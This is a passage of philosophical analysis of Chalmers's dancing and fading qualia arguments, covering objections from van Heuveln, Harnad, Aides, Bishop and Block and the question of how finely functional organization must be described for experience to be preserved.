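To rule out inversion, Chalmers needs some error that the systems in the middle of the red-to-blue series would have to make, and the fading argument does not supply one. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) explain that two different experiences can fit the same beliefs and dispositions equally well, so requiring experience to fit cognition narrows down the experiences a system might have without picking out one. Someone may be unable to say what is distinctive about his experience of red taken by itself, but he can say whether two colours look different to him. The dancing qualia argument relies on this ability to compare. Instead of a difference between two systems, which neither could detect, it considers a change in one person's experience, which we would expect that person to notice.

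### From ten stages to a switch

Suppose that inverted qualia are empirically possible, so that when Chalmers looks at an apple he has a red experience while his silicon isomorph has a blue one. A series of isomorphs leads from one to the other as before, but this time it does not matter how experience changes along the way. Chalmers considers only the stages at which chips have replaced 10 percent of the brain, 20 percent, and so on. He argues that experience must differ significantly between at least one pair of neighbouring stages, because red and blue are too different to be connected by ten unnoticeable steps. A difference is significant if one person who had both experiences could notice it.

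We can check this with a scale on which the smallest noticeable difference is 1. Ten steps that are each smaller than 1 add up to less than 10. If red and blue are 40 apart, at least one of the ten steps must be 4 or more, however unevenly the change is spread over the series.

There are therefore two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their material but have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers takes himself as one of them and calls the other Bill, who has chips in one small region where Chalmers has neurons. We can suppose that Bill sees blue, though any colour noticeably different from the one Chalmers sees would do.

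Surgeons build a silicon circuit just like Bill's and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup for one of his neural circuits. Its transducers pick up the same signals that the neural circuit receives, so the two circuits go through corresponding states. A switch decides which circuit affects the rest of the brain. Flipping the switch pushes the neural circuit's connections out of the way and attaches the silicon circuit's effectors in their place.

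Chalmers sees red before the operation. He presumably still sees red once the backup is in place, because the backup does not affect his processing. When the surgeons flip the switch, he becomes the same system as Bill, except for an idle neural circuit, which the surgeons could destroy. Bill sees blue, so Chalmers now sees blue too. If the surgeons flip the switch back and forth, red and blue "dance" before his eyes.

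Yet his functional organization develops exactly as it would have without the flip, so he does not start, exclaim or even lose his concentration. He also does not judge that his qualia have changed, since there has been no change in processing that could amount to such a judgment. He is rational and is looking straight at the apple, but he fails to notice that the colour he experiences has completely changed. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a significant change in his own experience, so he rejects the assumption that led to the dancing qualia.

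Chalmers adds that if we gave up this principle, we could not be sure that our own qualia are not dancing all the time. The molecules in a brain constantly move and change while the neurons keep doing the same work. Natural selection would favour keeping the neurons' functions stable, but not their other properties. If those other properties affected experience, our colour experiences might be switching without our noticing. He sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should change experience when changes inside the neurons do not. A biological theorist can give one, because neurons remain living neurons through their internal changes. The worry about unnoticed switching is more serious for anyone who thinks experience depends on finer physical details.

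Chalmers holds that the physical facts do not logically guarantee any experience. Hawthorne, in *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, argues that anyone who thinks this must accept that dancing qualia are possible in principle. He imagines two physical duplicates, Fred and Twin Fred. Someone tells each of them that the right side of his field of experience will change colour several times without his knowing. Fred sees red throughout, but Twin Fred's right side switches between red and blue. When they compare the two sides, both hesitantly judge that the colours match, and Twin Fred is sometimes wrong. Hawthorne doubts that this is really possible, but notes that the actual laws of nature may exclude such duplicates even if logic does not. Chalmers's argument requires only that the laws of nature exclude them.

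Surgeons might one day be able to perform the experiment. Chalmers thinks there would be no point, because he already knows he would report a constant shade of red. He also says the result would leave him more convinced, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. But, as with Schneider's chip test on exact isomorphs, he would give the same report whether or not his experience had changed.

### How large the circuit can be

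The circuit need not make up exactly one-tenth of the brain, but it has to be small enough for the same person to be present before and after the flip. If surgeons switched half of the brain at once, someone could reasonably say that they had created a new person, whose failure to notice a change would be no surprise. Chalmers suggests that the circuit could perhaps make up 20 or 25 percent of the brain before this became a problem. These are rough judgments about personal identity that he does not derive from a theory.

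The advantage of larger circuits is that fewer steps lead from the person to the isomorph, which leaves less room for an inversion made up of unnoticeable changes. Such an inversion can have ten steps with circuits of 10 percent, but only five with circuits of 20 percent and four with circuits of 25 percent. Smaller circuits make it more certain that the same person survives the flip, but they let larger inversions go unnoticed. Circuits of 5 percent would allow twenty steps, presumably still too few to get from red to blue.

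This trade-off may matter little in practice, because experience is unlikely to depend equally on every part of the brain. If colour experience depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could swap that whole area in one step and leave nearly all of the brain alone. Any inversion would then happen all at once, and the argument would apply even to the mildest inversion a person could notice.

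### Mild inversions, inattention, speed and history

Without that assumption about the visual cortex, the argument cannot exclude a very mild inversion. There may be nine intermediate shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, each indistinguishable from the next. If one person sees the first red and his isomorph sees the second, each flip could produce a change too small for anyone to be expected to notice. Chalmers does not see this as a threat, since the difference would be too slight to be interesting. He also thinks it would be odd if the laws of nature allowed small inversions but no large ones.

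An inversion might also affect only the parts of experience a person isn't attending to. Colours at the edge of the visual field could switch without the person noticing, even on Chalmers's principle. But then organization would fix the colours at the centre of attention, and something else would fix those at the edge. An inverted green at the edge would presumably have to turn back to red when the person attended to it. Chalmers finds this theoretically very unsatisfying.

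Ordinary failures of attention can also make the main case seem less absurd. People sometimes fail to notice that the person they are talking to has been replaced by someone else after a brief interruption. They were attending to the person, though perhaps not to the features that changed. If they had attended to those features, they could have noticed the change and said so, whereas no amount of attention would help in the switching case. Such examples weaken the general claim that people notice large changes, but they don't show that a large change could be impossible to notice.

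The argument does not apply directly to isomorphs that run at different speeds, because a circuit from a much faster system would not work properly in a slower brain. Surgeons could still use a version of the circuit that ran at the right speed, so the only remaining possibility is that the change of speed itself inverts experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to do this if nothing else could.

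The dancing qualia argument cannot rule out that experience depends on history, because a switch cannot change a person's past. For example, someone born in the Southern Hemisphere might experience green where a physical twin born in the North experiences red. Chalmers agrees that the past can affect experience by changing a person's physical structure, but here it would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain or its surroundings. He finds such a "nonlocal" effect implausible. The fading argument can compare systems with different histories, but it cannot exclude inversion. Neither argument therefore rules out an inversion that depends only on history, and the only objection to it is that such a law would be strange.

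### Whether anyone experiences the change

Van Heuveln and colleagues accept the series, the switch, and the principle that experience and cognition normally fit together, but they deny that anyone in the story experiences a change. In their version, Bob has a silicon duplicate of his visual cortex. "CarboBob" is Bob's body and brain with the original cortex connected, and "SiliBob" is the same body and brain with the silicon cortex connected. CarboBob sees a red apple, and SiliBob sees a blue one. When the switch flips, one system takes over from the other and there is a change of experience. According to van Heuveln and colleagues, Chalmers then assumes that there is an experience of change, which is a different claim and needs its own argument.

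They suspect that a misleading picture of the mind encourages this mistake. The experience belongs to the whole connected system, including the visual cortex, but Chalmers has written of colours dancing before the system's "inner eye", as though the cortex passed them to a viewer elsewhere in the brain. Van Heuveln and colleagues add that one could also describe two individuals, each drifting in and out of his own world of experience, but they offer this only as an alternative description. They advise against arguing over the number of individuals, because counting by material gives two and counting by organization gives one, and each method assumes what is in dispute.

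Chalmers replied that his argument needs a single person to have both experiences, but does not need him to notice the change. The absurdity, in Chalmers's view, is that the person would not notice. He also said he had kept the circuit small so that the same person would plausibly be present throughout, and that if 10 percent seems too much, 5 percent or less would do. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of equivocation, since few people would say that someone who had lost a small part of his visual cortex in an accident had been replaced by someone else.

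Van Heuveln and colleagues' argument from memory is harder to answer. They think it plausible that a person can experience a change of colour only by recalling how things looked before. On their account, the brain recalls an experience by using some of the mechanisms that produced it, rather than by retrieving it from a store. In Bob's case, these mechanisms belong to the cortex that has just been swapped. SiliBob therefore sees the apple as blue and also remembers it as blue, so to him it never changed colour.

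A defender can say that SiliBob is still badly wrong, because he misremembers how the apple looked a moment ago. The defender might also look for a smaller circuit that the brain uses to see colours but not to remember them. If surgeons swapped only that circuit, Bob would see blue while remembering red, and would still insist that nothing had changed. Whether such a circuit exists is an empirical question. If it doesn't, Bob's mistake is easier to accept than Chalmers suggests, because it concerns only the past. At each moment, he could be right about how vivid his present experience is and which colours in it differ.

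Van Heuveln and colleagues also imagine a switch that instantly replaces the whole brain with a copy in the other material and destroys the original. The copy, SiliBob, would be the same if the original, CarboBob, had never existed, so they see no reason why SiliBob should notice anything. A defender of the dancing qualia argument can reply that this switch replaces far more of the brain than the argument allows and may create a new person.

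In their final argument, they return to the original switch. Any experience of change would have to correspond to some physical state of SiliBob, but his physical state is the same as if he had been connected all along. He would not have noticed a change in that case, so he does not notice one now. Chalmers can accept this, since it shows only that he does not notice the change.

### Feeling compared with motion

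Chalmers argued that noticing should be defined functionally, so that a person could not notice a switch that preserves functional organization. If noticing is not defined functionally, he called it a "thin event" that could not affect the person's processing or even lead him to mention it. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, replies that noticing feels like something, and that the felt difference could be as great as that between day and night. The person would be unable to do anything about it, because Chalmers has stipulated that the person's behaviour and processing stay the same.

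Harnad compares feeling with motion. A computer simulation can mirror the causal structure of the solar system, in the sense that we can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for the planets and the forces between them, but nothing in the computer orbits anything. Chalmers agrees that flying and digestion depend on more than causal organization. We can see that a simulated planet does not move, whereas only the one who feels can tell whether there is any feeling. Harnad suggests that feeling might also be a dynamical property, which depends on the physical process obeying the right differential equations rather than running the right program. The flip could then turn feeling off, just as replacing the planets with a simulation would remove their motion. The system would still say that it was feeling something, but this would no longer be true.

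He objects that Chalmers rules out by assumption systems that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. He does not claim that such systems are possible. Nor does he claim that only neurons can feel, since other materials might have the right dynamics.

A defender can point out that the backup circuit does more than simulate neurons, because it takes in real signals and drives real cells, as an artificial heart pumps real blood. This weakens the comparison with a simulated solar system but does not fully answer the objection. An artificial heart works because pumping is the effect that matters, but what a circuit must do to support feeling is still in dispute. A chip could send all the right signals and still lack a dynamical property that feeling requires.

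The charge of argument by assumption is less convincing. Chalmers assumes that the two circuits have the same organization, but he does not infer from this alone that they support the same experience. He also needs the premise that a rational, attentive person can notice large changes in their own experience, which he presents as plausible but not certain. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025), which cites the thought experiment in support of organizational invariance, omits this premise from its summary and mentions only that a radical change in qualia would be undetectable. Harnad agrees that nobody else could detect the change. He disagrees with Chalmers about whether a change that makes no difference to processing could still be a large change in what someone feels.

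If, as Harnad holds, noticing is a feeling with no effect on processing, the person cannot remember it, reason about it or connect it with his other thoughts, at least if these are functional processes. He is much like Searle's patient, who silently panics while his voice carries on. Someone who accepts that possibility will not find dancing qualia absurd, but most people would want a reason to believe in mental events this isolated.

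### Circuits that drift apart

The argument also assumes that switching between two isomorphic circuits leaves the organization of the whole brain unchanged. Aides questions this in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* for brains in which some events are random. Even if the two circuits follow the same rules and receive the same inputs, random events could soon put them in different states. The rest of the brain would then receive outputs from each circuit in turn, and neither circuit might produce that sequence alone. Aides compares this to an algorithm with a random element that makes two slightly different videos. Either may look normal, but a video that alternates between their frames could look obviously wrong.

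The effect can be large. Suppose that each circuit stores and outputs one bit, which has a 1 percent chance of changing at every step, so the output of either circuit changes about once in 100 steps. The circuits start with the same bit but change independently. After 50 steps, there is a 43 percent chance that their bits differ. If a switch then alternates between the circuits at every step, the output will change on nearly half of the steps on average.

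Aides allows that the person might not notice this, since the noise we see with closed eyes and the ringing of tinnitus already seem to be like this. But if the person might notice, Chalmers cannot say that noticing is impossible.

A defender can solve the problem by copying the active circuit's state into the idle one just before each flip. In the example, the circuit that takes over then starts with the correct bit and has the usual 1 percent chance of changing it, so switching does not change the output's statistics. Van Heuveln and colleagues had already assumed such an update. Switching between two unsynchronized circuits made of real neurons would cause the same jumps, so noticing them would not show that silicon had changed anyone's qualia. Aides's objection shows that giving both circuits the same inputs is not enough if the brain is indeterministic.

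### What the switch adds to the fading argument

The dancing argument applies both to what kind of experience a system has and to whether it has any. If Robot had no experience, some neighbouring stages on the way to Robot would again differ noticeably, and switching between them would make a person's experience alternate between vivid and tepid. In 1995, Chalmers considered this a stronger objection to absent qualia than the fading argument. Joe is out of touch with his experience, but his experience need never change while he has it, whereas the dancing subject misses a sudden, striking change while he is paying attention.

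Chalmers later changed his mind, and Mogensen reports that by 2010 he regarded the fading argument as the stronger of the two. The memory objection gives this ranking some support, because Joe is wrong about his current experience, while SiliBob may be wrong only about his earlier experience.

The dancing qualia argument is also weaker if the switch removes experience altogether, since nobody notices a gap in consciousness. As Mogensen points out, the argument needs a change in someone who is conscious throughout. On Mogensen's own account of gradual replacement, a flip might cause such a gap. In the earlier example with 100 stages, only twenty steps separate a definite brain from something that is definitely not a brain, so a circuit replacing 20 percent of the brain could take someone from vivid experience to none in one flip. When the neurons took over again, the person would remember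 the interval as though they had been conscious, and this false memory would be their only mistake.

To rule out inversion, then, the argument needs someone who remains conscious while one of his circuits changes. The fading series can consist of separate people, but the switch has to operate inside one person, with most of his brain unchanged. That unchanged part makes it plausible that he is the same person after the switch, and because it keeps receiving the same signals, his judgments stay the same. The argument reaches a complete silicon isomorph only through a chain of such swaps, and each new circuit has to fit into the brain around it.

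## How fine the replaced parts must be

A chip that replaces one neuron has to send the signals that the neuron would send, but Chalmers does not require its insides to work like a neuron's. If the same rule applied to larger parts, a single device could replace the visual cortex, a hemisphere or the whole brain, as long as it sent the right signals, even if it contained nothing corresponding to neurons. Whether the replacement arguments cover such devices depends on what grain counts as fine enough.

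### Two readings of the grain clause

Chalmers requires a system's functional organization to be described in enough detail to determine its behavioural dispositions. He thinks the neural level is probably detailed enough, though a coarser level might be too. On a *behavioural reading* of this condition, a description is fine enough if it determines what the system would do after every possible sequence of inputs. On a *component reading*, it must also specify the parts whose interaction produces the behaviour, and give each part a set of states and an update rule.

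The readings differ because a description without parts can determine behaviour completely. The wheel with four stops gives the same outputs as the two registers. In principle the same conversion works for a brain. If a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with two relevant states each, we can give every combination of states its own label and copy the transitions between them. The result is a finite-state automaton with a single component and 2^(10¹¹) states, which determines everything the brain would do.

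Chalmers's other remarks favour the component reading. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he describes the relevant level as "fine enough to determine the causation of behavior", which concerns how behaviour is produced as well as what it is. He also holds that "two mentally distinct systems can have the same behavioral dispositions". This is hard to reconcile with the behavioural reading, on which any two systems that behave alike would share an organization at a fine enough grain, because they implement a common automaton, and would have the same experiences when in corresponding states.

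These remarks show what Chalmers meant. His arguments also do not support the behavioural reading as a bolder principle, because they depend on replacing a system part by part.

### One component, one swap

The fading argument requires a series of systems between a conscious person and a machine that implements the same single-label automaton. A one-component description allows no such series, because the only component to replace is the whole system. There is therefore no intermediate Joe who is conscious but wrong about his experience. If the machine feels nothing, experience ends in one step, but that step changes everything about the system except its behaviour, so it gives no reason to suspect a brute jump in the laws of nature.

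The dancing argument works only if the same person is present before and after the switch flips, so Chalmers limits the circuit to about a quarter of the brain at most. In a one-component system, the switch would replace the whole brain, and there would be no reason to think that the same person was present throughout or that his judgments had stayed the same.

Chalmers's limit on the size of a swap also roughly shows how coarse a description could be. If no swap may exceed a quarter of the brain, a description with equal-sized parts needs at least four of them, and if the limit is ten percent, it needs at least ten. Both numbers are far smaller than the number of neurons. The arguments therefore require a system of interacting parts, but the requirement that the person continue through the swaps does not by itself mean the parts must be as small as neurons.

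### Block's lookup table

A system may behave intelligently even though its internal processing is very simple. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined programmers who list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, and keep the strings in which one party to the conversation always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string. It repeats this for each new sentence, using only the strings that match the whole conversation so far. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can converse sensibly for an hour.

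He extended the idea from conversation to all behaviour. If a device over the sense organs rounded every stimulus finely enough, for example from 0.111… to 0.11, a person would notice no difference. Only a finite number of stimulus sequences could then occur in a finite time. Programmers could in principle list a response to each and build a robot that would act as a person would in every situation, for the length of time the list covered.

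Such a table for the two-register machine needs 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries, each with one stored output, to cover every input history of up to ten steps. No part of the table corresponds to the registers, but each entry can still be given one of the labels A to D. The history 1, 0 takes the registers from 00 to 01 and then to 10, so its entry gets the label C. The entries for the histories 0 and 0, 0 both get A. With these labels, every rule of the four-label automaton holds for the ten steps the table covers.

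The same labelling works for any deterministic brain, because each history of inputs leads from a given starting state to exactly one later state. A single-label description therefore doesn't distinguish the brain from the table, even if it has a separate label for every total state of the neurons. On the behavioural reading, the robot with the table would have the person's experiences.

Few people would accept this, although Block's argument is about intelligence and does not show that the table lacks experience. He thought the machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and added that this would be equally true if it had come into existence by accident. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If that is right, the table is not a counterexample to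 a behaviourist account of intelligence, but the reply does not make it more plausible that looking up stored answers produces a headache.

A defender of the behavioural reading could object that no such table could physically exist. Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He needed only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. But Chalmers's principle is meant to be a law of nature, so it may not have to cover a table that is physically impossible.

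Even a lookup table that replaced a single neuron would be too large to build. A cell with 100 input lines, each active or silent in any given millisecond, can receive about 10³⁰ different patterns in one millisecond and 10⁹⁰ different sequences in three, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But this limit defends the behavioural reading only against counterexamples that use lookup tables. Other machines might reproduce a brain's behaviour in a reasonable amount of space while being organized quite differently.

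### A device that takes over the brain

Someone might try to reach such a machine gradually. Chalmers does not discuss this case, which is a harder test of the grain clause than the lookup table. At the first stage, a device replaces one neuron, as in the fading argument. At the second, a new device replaces that neuron and its neighbour together. It must send the rest of the brain the signals the pair would have sent, at the right times and for every possible sequence of incoming signals, but nothing inside it needs to correspond to either cell. The device then takes over a third neuron, a fourth and so on, until it has replaced the whole brain and connects directly to the sensory and motor nerves. The person's behaviour never changes, and the neurons that remain at each stage do exactly what they would have done anyway.

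A replacement device can have far fewer states than the cells it replaces. Suppose twenty cells, each either on or off, count incoming pulses in binary, and the group's only output shows whether the count is odd. Together the cells have 1,048,576 possible states, but a device with two states could replace them all without affecting the rest of the brain.

If the device that replaces the whole brain has no experience, experience must either end suddenly or fade somewhere along the series. A sudden end is easier to accept here than in Chalmers's case, because the devices at two neighbouring stages may work on completely different principles even though they replace almost the same neurons. Losing experience between those stages would not mean that experience depended on one neuron.

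We can make the steps smaller, however. The surgeons could first replace every neuron with its own chip, as Chalmers describes. They could then merge the chips two at a time, and afterwards remove, one at a time, internal distinctions that make no difference to behaviour. No stage would involve a complete redesign, so it would again be strange for experience to end suddenly.

The case for a mistaken subject is weaker with the growing device. Joe had to be wrong because he was an isomorph of the original person and so kept that person's beliefs, but the device may not preserve them. If having a belief requires a certain internal organization, beliefs will deteriorate as the device takes over the parts of the brain that form them. By the end, the device may produce the words "what a brilliant red" without judging anything. Experience and belief could then fade together, much as they do when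 someone falls asleep, except that the person's speech would stay normal. The argument therefore fails at the premise that some system in the middle is conscious, fully rational and badly mistaken about its own experience.

Someone can reject this diagnosis by requiring less for belief. If Pelczar is right that beliefs depend only on how the brain's output cells respond to its input cells, then the device preserves all of them, and the fading argument would apply to the entire series and support experience in the final device. The coarsest organization the argument can support therefore depends on how coarse an organization is enough for belief.

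Even without Pelczar's view, the argument covers some large replacements. Suppose the device has so far replaced only the visual areas. The rest of the brain receives its usual signals and forms its usual judgments, using the same neurons as before. If the person has lost visual experience, he is still conscious and rational, since he hears the crowd and can reason about the score, but he is wrong about everything he thinks he sees. He makes Joe's mistake, but only about vision, and the loss of beliefs does not explain it. If the visual areas are small enough, the dancing argument also applies, because the person would not notice when a switch replaced his visual neurons with the device.

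A reader who finds Joe's mistake incredible when chips replace neurons therefore has some reason to think visual experience would survive here too. Chalmers could reply that his premise concerns only people with no functional pathology, and that visual areas without their normal organization are pathological. But he attributed some blind people's denial of their blindness to damage in the mechanisms that form beliefs, and those mechanisms are intact in this case.

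Schwitzgebel's objection to the fading argument is also stronger here. As in his model of introspection, the device would return the normal signal whatever the person was experiencing. In Chalmers's case, only someone who thinks the material matters has a reason to expect experience to change. But this device is also organized differently from the visual cortex, so many functionalists would have a reason to expect a change too.

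These cases help to explain a vague phrase in Chalmers's account. Chalmers says that replacing "sufficiently small parts" of a system with others that do the same local job preserves the system's organization. He gives a neuron as an example but does not say how small is small enough. If parts could be any size, replacing the whole system would also count as preserving its organization, and behaviour alone would fix experience.

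The growing device suggests that a part is small enough for the fading argument if none of the subject's beliefs depend on how that part is organized inside. A neuron plausibly meets this condition and parts of the visual cortex might, but a whole hemisphere surely does not. This would explain why the neural level is a fairly safe choice and why a coarser one might also work. However, this condition is no more exact than our understanding of what a belief requires.

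The dancing argument has another limit when the device is large. Suppose a device that has replaced 30 percent of the brain is swapped for a new one that replaces slightly more. The switch then exchanges at least 30 percent of the brain, which is more than the quarter Chalmers suggests, even though only a few more neurons have been replaced. Small modifications to the existing device would avoid this problem, but they would still remove the structure on which beliefs may depend.

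### Homunculi who keep records

The growing device resembles Chalmers's homunculi, who take over one another's tasks until a single homunculus does the work of every neuron. Chalmers thinks experience would survive in that case, but the number of components in his system stays the same as the number of homunculi falls. Each neuron still has a slip of paper showing its current state, and the homunculus updates each slip according to the states on the others. In the counting example, he would keep twenty slips, while the growing device would record only whether the count was odd.

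In the two-register machine, x takes the old value of y, and y's new value depends on the old value of x. A homunculus who updates x first must keep a copy of its old value until he has updated y. The slips match the registers at the end of each round, but not at every moment in between. The two systems therefore have the same organization only if one step of the machine corresponds to a whole round of the homunculus's work.

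Chalmers even allows the last homunculus to memorize the records and do the calculations in his head. A memorized number may have no separate place in the homunculus's brain, so this case fits only if Chalmers relaxes his requirement that each component have its own region.

Block also imagined a robot controlled by one homunculus, but that homunculus keeps no record for each neuron. He has a machine table on the wall of his compartment, and the robot is in a given state when he is attending to the corresponding column. The column he attends to is the only record of the robot's state, so this is a one-component system in the strict sense.

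Block used this example to answer William Lycan, who had argued that people deny experience to a homunculus-filled head because they look too closely at its parts. Lycan pointed out that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a person's sensory cortex might find it just as absurd that the bouncing molecules had anything to do with experience. Block replied that a robot with only one homunculus has no crowd of workers to distract anyone. The two single-homunculus systems look alike from outside, but Chalmers's argument supports experience only in the one whose slips of paper preserve the brain's organization.

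### Neurons that replay a single run

The growing device responds correctly to every input but does not keep the brain's parts. A system can also keep every part but lose the responses. Suppose an experimenter records what every cell in an artificial brain does during ten seconds of the basketball game, then returns the brain to its starting state and gives it exactly the same inputs again. During this second run, the experimenter replaces the cells one at a time with replay units, which ignore their inputs and send out the signals recorded from the cells they replace. The remaining cells receive the same signals as before, so nothing in the run appears to change. Once every cell has been replaced, there are billions of separate units, each in the right state at the right time, but none affects any other.

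| Replacement | Separate state for every neuron | Right response to inputs that do not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| One chip per neuron | Yes | Yes |
| One homunculus with written records | Yes | Yes |
| Growing device | No | Yes |
| Replay units | Yes | No |

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) used a similar transformation to argue that computation cannot explain experience. He begins with a wheel, described by Alan Turing, that turns through a third of a circle each second unless a brake stops it. The wheel's rules therefore branch on whether the brake is on. If we know the brake will stay off for six seconds, we can ignore the rules for a braked wheel and describe the run as positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's mileage counter can match this run as it counts from 1 to 6 if we treat its readings 1 and 4 as the wheel's first position, 2 and 5 as its second, and 3 and 6 as its third.

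Bishop then imagines a robot whose program copies the organization of a conscious system. A red square stays in front of its camera. Bishop deletes every branch of the program that the robot will not take. After enough deletions, the robot would do the same thing whatever happened. If its experience of red faded along the way, then deleting instructions it was never going to use must have caused the fading. Bishop finds that implausible, so he infers that the final robot sees red if the original did. But a counter can go through an equivalent sequence of states, and so, by Putnam's reasoning, can any open physical system. Functionalism would then imply that experience is everywhere, which Bishop takes as a reason to reject it.

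In a reply on his website, Chalmers says it is not obvious how these deletions would work in a combinatorial-state automaton, but he grants that something like them may be possible. Replacing components one at a time with replay units is one way to do it. His main objection is that the change would gradually destroy the system's beliefs and other cognitive states. The fading argument relies on those states staying the same, so the argument does not apply.

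Bishop had anticipated an appeal to sensitivity to inputs. He supposes that the robot's image memory is stuck on a red square. The robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program is unchanged and reads the same data as before. He argues that its experience should therefore be the same, perhaps like a hallucination of red. Chalmers agrees that a system can be conscious without responding to its surroundings, but he distinguishes this from losing the sensitivity of its internal processes. He compares an ordinary person and a blind person with a humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain states, and thinks it most plausible that only the humanoid lacks experience.

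If someone unexpectedly asked the person in the middle of the series for the score, the remaining cells would respond, but the replay units would continue playing their recordings, and the answer would probably be nonsense. In that sense, the person's rational capacities are no longer intact. But nobody does ask, so this reply works only if having a belief now depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances. Most accounts of belief imply that it does, because someone who believes that the game has started would normally say so if asked. It is less obvious that present experience should depend on such facts, and Maudlin's argument about idle machinery raises the same doubt. Chalmers answers that it is hard to see how any physical property could affect consciousness, so facts about what would happen pose no special problem.

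*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), a conference talk, presents Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computation involves little or no causation, then which computation a system performs depends too much on the observer to support a law about experience. According to the talk, a strongly causal notion of computation, like Chalmers's, is much more plausible. But that notion makes unused branches part of the computation, and Bishop's argument relies on deleting them.

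Chalmers's reply is incomplete if the replacement begins in the visual areas. With replay units there and ordinary cells everywhere else, the person can still reason, answer questions and form beliefs. If he has lost visual experience, he is rational but wrong about what he sees, and damage to his beliefs cannot explain the error. Chalmers could accept that visual experience survives at this stage, because organizational invariance implies only that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences, not that systems with different organizations must have different experiences. Chalmers would then have to say that the loss of experience begins only when the replay reaches the cells that support thought.

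### Organization inside the neuron

A neuron is itself a complicated system of membranes, ion channels, enzymes and genes. A chip that replaces it discards that organization and reproduces only the cell's effects on other cells. At the molecular level of description, Chalmers's first chip is already a small version of the growing device, so anyone who thinks that experience depends on processes inside neurons can object to the first replacement.

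Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that the fine details of what living cells do depend heavily on their chemistry, so a machine made of other materials could share a brain's organization only in coarse outline. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, similarly argues from within functionalism that the more fully we describe what neurons do, the fewer materials could do it. For example, a neuron responds to diffusing chemicals as well as electrical signals, and it changes its connections as it works. If functionalists include all this in the organization, their theory may apply to very little besides living tissue.

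One possible reason to use this finer grain is that the extra details affect the signals that cells send. A description of electrical activity alone would then not determine what the person does, so it would be too coarse even on the behavioural reading. Chalmers can add the missing variables, just as he adds glial cells if they affect processing. He doubts that thinking depends on the tenth decimal place of some quantity, because random noise in the brain would drown out such small differences. A simulation that rounds the quantity might not behave exactly as the brain did on a given occasion, but it would behave as the brain might have done with slightly different noise.

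The other possible reason is that processes inside a neuron matter to experience whether or not they affect its signals. Chalmers's arguments count against this, at least for readers who accept his premises. A single neuron does not form beliefs, so replacing its insides does not change the person's beliefs, and if their experience changed greatly, they would be badly mistaken about it. The same reasoning gives Chalmers a principled way to accept a device that replaces a single neuron but reject a single device that replaces the whole brain.

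Artificial models of neurons show how complicated the required signals are. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, from its inputs. They needed networks with five to eight layers to predict the output with millisecond precision. When they removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated cell, a much simpler network was enough.

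In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same input-output relationship with a different design, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, which has fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters. This model and the earlier deep network send nearly the same signals but have very different internal structures, and neither copies the cell's channels and membranes one by one. Both approximate a simulated cell's electrical behaviour, so they do not show that a chip could reproduce a living neuron with all its chemical effects. But they make it credible that a compact device could do much of what a neuron does without sharing its internal organization.

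### Commander Data and the grain of common sense

A system at the other extreme matches people only in ways that common sense recognizes. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) calls such a system a "merely superficial isomorph" and gives the example of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Data has states that play the roles of beliefs, desires and pains, and they interact as common sense would lead us to expect. The state that plays the role of pain makes him moan, for example. But he need not match people in ways that psychologists had to discover, such as the Weber–Fechner law, according to which a stronger stimulus has to change by more before a person notices the difference. His brain, which might be made of etched silicon, works on different principles from a human one.

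Data has more internal organization than a lookup table. He can say whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow only because he has an internal space of colours that works like a human's. Block regards this as a reason to take Data's experience seriously. But surgeons cannot turn a person into Data by swapping corresponding parts, because the belief that it is raining is not a piece of tissue, like a neuron or a brain region, that they could remove and replace with Data's version.

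A device that replaces more and more of the brain might still lead from a person to something like Data. If every stage kept the roles that common sense assigns to beliefs, and if those roles are enough for belief, the person would go on believing that the uniforms were bright red. If his experience faded, he would be as badly mistaken as Joe. The fading argument could then support the claim that a functional organization much coarser than the level of neurons fixes experience. It is unclear whether such a series exists, because the half-converted systems would have to combine two brains that work on different principles.

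Block also gives a reason not to identify experience with Data's common-sense organization. Suppose psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. Identifying pain with the state that makes people moan and seek relief might help explain the moaning, but not the change in pitch. Block sees no good reason why the effects known to common sense should have a special explanation. Identifying pain with the state that has all of pain's effects would avoid the problem, but the full list would include details of human physiology, so Data would by definition not count as having pain.

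Experiments on Data would not easily settle which details matter. In humans, the reported intensity of a sensation equals the strength of the stimulus raised to some power, with a different power for each sense. If Data does not follow this rule, it may be because he has no experience, or because the rule applies only to human brains. Block argues that we could not decide between these explanations without knowing whether Data was conscious. He concludes that we have no idea what evidence would give us rational grounds for belief either way, although he allows that this might change. He also leaves open which common-sense facts determine the grain of Data's similarity to us.

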